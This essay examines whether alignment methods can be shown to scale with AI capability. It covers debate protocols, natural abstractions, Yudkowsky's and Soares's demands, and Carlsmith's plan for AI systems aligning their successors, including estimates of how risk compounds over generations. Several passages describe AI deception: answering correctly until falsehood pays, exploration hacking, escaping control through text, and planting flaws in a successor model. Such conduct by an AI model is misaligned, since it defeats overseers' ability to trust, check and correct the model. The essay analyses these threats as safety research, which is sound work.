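In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players in what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. Small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, debated questions about long passages of text, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Bob's estimates didn't steadily improve, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob kept guessing close to 50% even though he had the passage.

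Guan and Hou call the failure structural but say it doesn't refute the theory. They blame it partly on the size of their models and the shallowness of the debates, and they didn't test whether the method prevents obfuscated arguments. Their standard training run lasted at most 100 rounds and updated Alice only every fifth round, so she received at most about 20 updates. Her failure to change is weak evidence that longer training would fail too. But the experiment doesn't confirm that trained models reach the equilibrium, keep their arguments stable or correctly judge all their smaller claims, and no other experiment is known to have confirmed any of this for this protocol.

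Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate* that she was really impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. She wanted more experiments on making debate work in practice.

A defender of the criteria would first challenge the assumption about equilibrium, because much of the hard problem would already be solved if training always made a system behave as the equilibrium requires. Soares expects a system to gain abilities from sources other than its training, and a system that argues honestly because honesty earns the most reward in debates might behave differently outside them. UK AISI also lists as an open problem exploration hacking, where a player avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

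The guarantee also holds only on average over some range of questions. A deceptive system could answer nearly all of them correctly and save its false answers for the few occasions when they would be useful. People might also later ask it questions outside that range. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. This would be a valuable warning sign, but it depends on Bob playing well, since a dishonest Alice could earn a high reward against a poor opponent.

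*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a different kind of formal guarantee, for a method that restrains a system during use. The method relies partly on conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a limit on future errors. Such limits usually hold only if the new cases resemble the old ones, so a defender of the criteria would doubt that they still apply after the sharp left turn.

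The debate theorem therefore meets the demand for a result with no ceiling on ability, but only by assuming something close to what the no-assumption condition forbids. However, it states that assumption precisely enough for others to test.

### Wentworth's pairing of tests and theorems

Wentworth's plan to pair tests on existing systems with theorems about new ones rests on the idea of natural abstractions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his introduction to the project, divides this idea into three claims, two of which are empirical and so have to be tested in the real world. One is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. For example, predicting how fast a sled will go requires knowing its weight and the slope of the hill, but not the position of every atom. The other is that people's ordinary concepts are summaries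 of this kind.

The third claim, which Wentworth calls convergence, is that many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries. This claim is the most relevant to the growth condition, and ideally he would prove it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes to understand abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that "generalize robustly".

If this worked, it would avoid a problem with the debate theorem, which is that it may get harder to train a Bob who can keep up with Alice as AI systems become more capable. Suppose someone proved that any system that predicts the world efficiently must use certain summaries. More capable systems would presumably predict the world more efficiently, so they would fit this theorem's assumption better than present ones do. Researchers could test the theorem on weak systems and have a reason, beyond those tests, to expect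 it to hold for strong ones.

Nobody has proved a result that does all this. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's agenda, says that he states most of his definitions, theorems and proofs only informally, which makes it easy to confuse what he has proved with what he conjectures. A defender would also ask whether a system that had rebuilt its own way of thinking would still satisfy the assumptions. Even if it did, the theorem would cover what the system understands, not what it pursues.

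### What is left of the objection

Deception is the best reason to think the growth condition can never be met. If a system is trying to fool its overseers, an experiment might measure only how well it succeeds. But when researchers deliberately use a weak overseer, they can know things that the overseer doesn't. Burns and colleagues, for example, had the correct answers and withheld them from the student. A team could likewise train a strong model to mislead a weak overseer, increase the model's abilities further, and check when the overseer was fooled. The team could state in advance how large the gap between model and overseer would have to be before it expected its method to fail.

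The claim that no research could satisfy the criteria is too broad. People can already test whether weak supervision carries over to a stronger system, and they can prove results that hold however capable the system is. The narrower problem is that once a system is more capable than the experimenters as well as the overseer, the experimenters can no longer check its answers themselves. They have to rely on an argument whose assumptions they have tested only on weaker systems. Nobody has such an argument about a trained system's goals after a large gain in ability. Whether the argument would have to cover every possible level of ability is a separate question.

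Researchers could do much more of this work than they do now. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

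## Whether a solution must hold at every level of capability

Under the strongest version of the growth condition, a method must keep working on AI arbitrarily smarter than people. No set of experiments could show that a method does this. If researchers who worry about the hard problem would accept nothing less, critics could fairly call the demand impossible. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask for less, and some researchers think nobody needs to plan so far ahead.

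### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

The demand for safety at any level of ability most closely resembles a test that Yudkowsky proposes in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He suggests that designers of advanced AI imagine their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they predict that it would do something catastrophic, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the system is to gain such power. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that a particular alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket. Engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would show that they had handled some general case wrongly. The test is more lenient than it sounds, because a system can pass it by stopping. For example, it could notice when it has gained an ability nobody has approved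 and pause until a programmer gives permission. Developers can also add barriers based on their estimates of the system's real powers, but Yudkowsky recommends these only as a second line of defence.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar. He says he would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He isn't asking for provable alignment, exactly human values, or certainty that the AGI won't kill everyone. The engineering task has to be what he calls a pivotal act, one that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. The AGI must therefore be capable enough for the task, but it needn't be as intelligent as possible. He also says that nothing he describes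 is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Soares accepts the same 50% threshold in a footnote to his June 2022 post, and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. He asks for a system that stays aligned through the sharp left turn, or one that people can realign afterwards. The sharp left turn is a single transition, and a system can go through it while remaining far from any limit on intelligence. He says that people outdo chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills, although human thinking is not especially rigorous in an absolute sense.

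Soares illustrates what he wants with a problem from Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells though not of molecules, and then do nothing else. Only a very capable AI could copy the cells. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, people have shown that they can direct it, and if it then stops, they have probably shown that it is corrigible. The task is very hard, but it doesn't require anyone to trust the AI with unlimited power. For the first AGI systems, Soares recommends simple, limited goals that would end the period of greatest danger.

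"Arbitrarily smarter" therefore describes the omnipotence test accurately, at least for safety, but overstates the other two demands. This answers part of the objection, since the impossibility of testing every level is no objection to asking for better than even odds on one task. The rest of the objection still applies, because an AI strong enough for the task would be too dangerous to test freely, and nobody knows how to meet even that lower standard.

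Developers might still want a method with no known limit because they can't tell how capable their next system will be. Suppose they know a method works up to a certain level and are 90% sure the system will stay below it. They then have a 10% chance of running a system their method doesn't cover. They could reduce this risk without covering every possible level, by using a method that works at somewhat higher levels or a system that stops when it passes the limit.

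### Carlsmith on arbitrary power

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of the field has aimed too high. In rough notes published under the same title in 2024, he recalls that when he first read Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, solving alignment seemed to mean learning to build AI that people would happily give more or less arbitrary power. He now thinks this is the wrong standard.

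A person can trust an accountant with her tax return even if she wouldn't trust him as a dictator. How he would behave with absolute power matters only if he is likely to get it. In his notes, Carlsmith likewise treats how much power AI systems have as something people can influence. He says the world becomes "vulnerable to alignment" when AI systems are in a position to take over, so that people are safe only if the systems choose not to. People could try to prevent this. If they fail, they could still try to give the systems motives that keep them from attempting a takeover, or to make sure that any attempt fails.

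Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that act against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant powers on the planet, leaving people sidelined or dead. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. Anyone who fails at the first goal has failed at alignment. Otherwise, he distinguishes three outcomes:

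- People **avoid** the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. This is the current situation, though he doubts it will last.
- They **handle** it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. They might, for example, be able to use them only for mathematics.
- They **solve** it if they build such agents, keep control, and can safely put those abilities to use.

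People could get the main benefits while only avoiding or handling the problem, for instance by using many narrower systems. Carlsmith would also give up some benefits if safety required it, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure". He and Soares would agree that a plan to avoid the problem isn't a solution to it. But Carlsmith still counts such a plan as a way of not failing, so it is harder to mistake for a poor attempt at a solution.

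Carlsmith's definition of a solution is demanding because it covers superintelligence, by which he means AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. In the notes, he explicitly declines to settle for an AGI that does something impressive with a strawberry and has a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, any method that solved Carlsmith's version of the problem would have to keep working through it.

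### Scaling as a separate requirement

The notes also divide a safety goal into six components, which people can set independently.

| Component | What it covers | What Carlsmith requires for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | What the AI can do | Long-term planning and vastly superhuman general ability |
| Safety properties | What the AI must not do | It doesn't cause or join a bad AI takeover |
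| Elicitation | What work people can get from it | Enough to contribute significantly to the main benefits |
| Competitiveness | How the method compares with other ways of building similar AI | Good enough that nobody else causes a takeover with a less safe system |
| Verification | How confident people are that they have met the first four goals | Strictly speaking, none |
| Scaling | How confident they are that the method would work on more capable models | Strictly speaking, none |

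The last two rows follow from Carlsmith's choice to define an outcome, though they look careless. If people built a safe superintelligence by luck, they would have avoided disaster whether or not they understood why. He still considers verification important in practice.

A researcher choosing an agenda today needs some reason other than luck to think that her method will work on systems more capable than any she has tested, which is what the growth condition requires. Carlsmith can say that no scaling is necessary because he measures scaling from the point at which superintelligence exists, while the growth condition applies from today's systems onward. He has a good argument that nobody needs a method now for capabilities beyond superintelligence, but a method developed today would still have to scale from present AI to the superintelligence he has in mind.

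### Letting AI align its successors

Carlsmith rejects a standard he calls "safety at all scales", which would require people to be in a position to scale safely up to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build. He thinks people should aim for a first superintelligence that is safe to use and then get its help with the next, rather than try to foresee now all the difficulties of building such systems. If it tried its hardest and reported that it couldn't find a safe way to go further, people would have to deal with that, but he thinks they wouldn't have done better by themselves.

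He also sees a case for an earlier milestone, in which people get safe help from AI that isn't yet superintelligent but can greatly improve their prospects. This leads to a more modest plan in which developers align a system capable enough to do alignment research, use it to work out how to align a somewhat more capable one, and repeat.

The plan changes the logical form of the demand. If H(T, c) again means that a system at level c, aligned by method T, keeps to its intended goal, the strongest growth condition asks for one method that works at every level:

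∃T ∀c H(T, c)

The plan needs only some method for each level, which may be a different one each time:

∀c ∃T H(T, c)

Alignment has to hold at each level of capability that AI systems reach, but the same solution doesn't have to work at all of them. If people stop building more capable systems, no solution is needed for the levels beyond that point.

Someone still has to find each method in time, and for this the plan relies on an induction. Let A(n) mean that generation n is safe to use and does alignment research honestly and competently. The plan then has two premises:

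A(1)

If A(n), then A(n + 1), for each further generation that people build.

If both premises are true, every generation is safe. The first concerns systems not far beyond today's, so people can partly test it. The second must hold at every step, and it requires several things.

The helper must be good enough at research to align a system more capable than itself. It must also be willing to do so, and must make its successor equally willing, since the chain would end with a generation that was safe but wouldn't help. People need some way to tell sound research from research that only looks sound, or they could build the next generation on a mistake. The work must also be finished before somebody else builds the next generation without it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that building a weak, safe system isn't enough, because others will soon be able to build stronger ones.

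The size of each step matters too. When Christiano considered a similar induction for ELK, each step was one small update to a network. A new generation of AI could be a much larger step. If the sharp left turn happened between one generation and the next, the helper would have to align a system from after the turn with experience only of systems from before it. Human researchers are in much the same position now.

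### How errors add up

Even a reliable step becomes risky when people repeat it. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of successfully aligning the next, the chances are independent, and any failure is fatal. The chance that ten steps in a row succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

To have a 90% chance of getting through all ten, people would need each step to be about 99% reliable.

But the risk may change from step to step. Later helpers would be better researchers, which should make each step safer, but they would also have to align more capable systems, which might make each step more dangerous. The table compares three invented cases.

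| Chance that a step fails | Chance of success after 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 86% | 60% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 91% | 90% |
| 1% at first, then 1.5 times as much each time | 95% | 27% |

The third case has the best chance of success after three steps and the worst after ten, so people could learn little from a few early successes about which case they were in. To judge the later steps, they would need to know whether the helpers' research was improving faster than the problem was getting harder.

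In the second case, the risks shrink quickly enough that the overall chance of success stays at about 90% however many more steps people take. A chain of methods can therefore offer lasting safety even if no single method works at every level of capability. If the risk per step stays fixed, however small, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail, so developers need to stop after a limited number of generations or find a way to reduce the risk.

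These figures assume that nobody notices a failure in time to correct it. If people caught four out of five failures and safely tried again, a 5% risk per step would fall to 1%, and the chance of getting through ten steps would rise to about 90%. This works only if people can see the failures and a failed system lets them replace it. The most dangerous failure would be for a system to do convincing research while leaving a flaw in its successor, because people would catch few such failures.

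### Whether the helper already poses the problem

Pessimists can reply that an AI able to solve the hard problem would already pose it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a related argument about pivotal acts, which are tasks that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He says nobody has found one that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous itself. People want the AI's help with what they can't work out themselves, and he thinks providing it requires a dangerous level of ability. He is writing about acts such as burning GPUs, but the argument seems to extend to research assistants. Original alignment research involves forming new ideas in a field where no program can check the answers. Byrnes considers the ability to do this independently, and to keep building on the results, the mark of the sharp left turn.

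Soares makes a similar point about ELK's reporter, which he thinks may need abilities that first appear in systems that have already taken the sharp left turn. Developers would then need the solution before they could safely use the system that was supposed to find it.

The disagreement is partly about whether a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe before AI becomes useful enough to make the hard problem solvable in time. If so, developers must align a dangerous system without that help. Otherwise, they have a period in which they can get help at modest risk.

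One answer is that the helper doesn't have to solve the problem alone. Carlsmith writes in his notes that it is plausible that large numbers of fast AI agents, each only somewhat smarter than a person, could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence, and would probably be safer. Soares himself regards alignment as a normal scientific problem that people could master. If that would take them a century, AI assistants that made them ten times faster would cut it to a decade, without anyone, human or AI, needing an idea that was beyond human researchers.

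But faster thinking doesn't give people more chances to fail safely. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. Assistants could do a hundred years of work in less time and run more experiments on weak systems, but they couldn't let people try again after a catastrophe. This answer is therefore stronger against Soares's complaint that too little work goes into the hard problem than against Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

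A second answer is that danger depends on a system's circumstances as well as its ability. A research assistant that can only read papers and propose proofs has fewer ways to cause harm than one that controls a company's computers. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing text for them to read. An assistant's influence is also hard to restrict without making it useless, since its purpose is to tell people how to build the next AI. If people followed its designs, a dishonest assistant could cause harm without escaping its restrictions.

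People might also be able to recognize good research that they couldn't have produced, as a mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. This works well for theorems and repeatable experiments. It is harder to judge whether a theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems, or whether a list of possible failures is complete, and the hard problem depends heavily on such judgements. An assistant could still do a great deal of checkable work and leave those judgements to people, but nobody knows how much of the problem is checkable, so it is unclear whether this would be enough.

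A particular worry about the induction is that the list of possible failures will be incomplete. Yudkowsky argues that if AIs start behaving well to deceive their developers about as early as a typical problem of superintelligence appears, about half of the other problems will first appear later. An assistant would then have to anticipate problems that neither it nor its developers had ever seen. A defender of the plan can answer that each generation needs to anticipate only the next one's problems, which is easier if they arrive a few at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect many of them to arrive together.

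Even Carlsmith, who calls such helpers a key source of hope, expects AI that falls short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in some important fields, and therefore to raise some of the same difficulties. In a later essay in the series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he separates the technical facts about alignment, such as which kinds of training produce an AI that schemes against its developers, from people's ability to cope with those facts. AI helpers could increase the range of facts that people can cope with, but they can't change the facts themselves. The order of the two thresholds is partly such a fact, and people can make it only slightly more favorable, for example by training assistants that are good at alignment research and poor at hacking.

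### The companies' plans

In 2022, OpenAI made automating alignment research part of its published plan. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* asked whether a model built for this purpose would also speed up AGI development elsewhere in the company. The critique argued that aligned AGI was probably much harder to build than unaligned AGI, so it would be surprising if a research assistant helped more with safety than with capabilities. But it allowed that an assistant that helped capabilities more might still do more good than harm, depending on what the different parts of alignment turned out to require.

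Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI needs five. If an assistant makes alignment research four times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, alignment will take two and a half years and dangerous AI one year and eight months. The assistant has sped up alignment more and shortened the gap, but dangerous AI still arrives first. For alignment to finish first in this example, its speedup would have to be more than twice that of capabilities. A company could also hold back its capabilities research and use the assistant for alignment instead, though this would help only if its competitors were far enough behind or did the same.

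By August 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers were carrying out a small part of such a plan by working on alignment failures that existing tests can measure. To work on the hard problem, they would first have to help design a test that both Soares and his critics would accept.
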